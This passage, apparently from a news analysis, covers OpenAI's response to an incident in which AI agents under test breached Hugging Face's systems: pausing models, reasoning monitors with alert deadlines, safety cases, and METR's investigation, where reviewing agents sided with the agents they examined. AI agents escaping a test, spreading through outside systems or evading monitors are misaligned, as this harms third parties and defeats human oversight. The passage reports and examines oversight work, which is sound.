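OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, and put the model's files in restricted storage. It also delayed its main training runs. Such a pause takes effect before a system acts, so it doesn't depend on anyone reacting quickly. But the developer decides when it ends, and is held back while competitors carry on. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

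The company is also extending its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every agent that uses tools. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is developing tools to end tests automatically when staff don't respond, and to halt every test of a given type at once.

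Responding within an hour would probably have been fast enough in July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents then took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's estimate is likely to be optimistic, because it improved the monitor using what it learned from this attack. Monitoring also relies on agents continuing to write down what they are doing in a form that others can read.

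A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. Requiring one would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the system. Before the restart on 7 July, OpenAI would have had to support a claim such as "the agents cannot reach the internet". It could have pointed to the flaw it had just closed, but a competent reviewer would then have asked why it believed there were no others, who had looked for them, and how staff would know if the claim were false. OpenAI now promises to settle who may approve a restart after an incident. This helps, but the quality of the decision will depend on what evidence that person must see first.

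METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings. Its own investigation is the best example so far. OpenAI gave the three investigators six days on its premises, about 1,300 unredacted transcripts and roughly $400,000 worth of free computing, though METR took no payment. The investigators corrected the simpler account that the agents were only trying to get the answers, and published evidence that was embarrassing for OpenAI.

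OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the company responded to the attack. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit that they weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A regulator with a legal right of access would not have to weigh that risk.

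The investigators had far more text than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made errors that the investigators caught only later, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.
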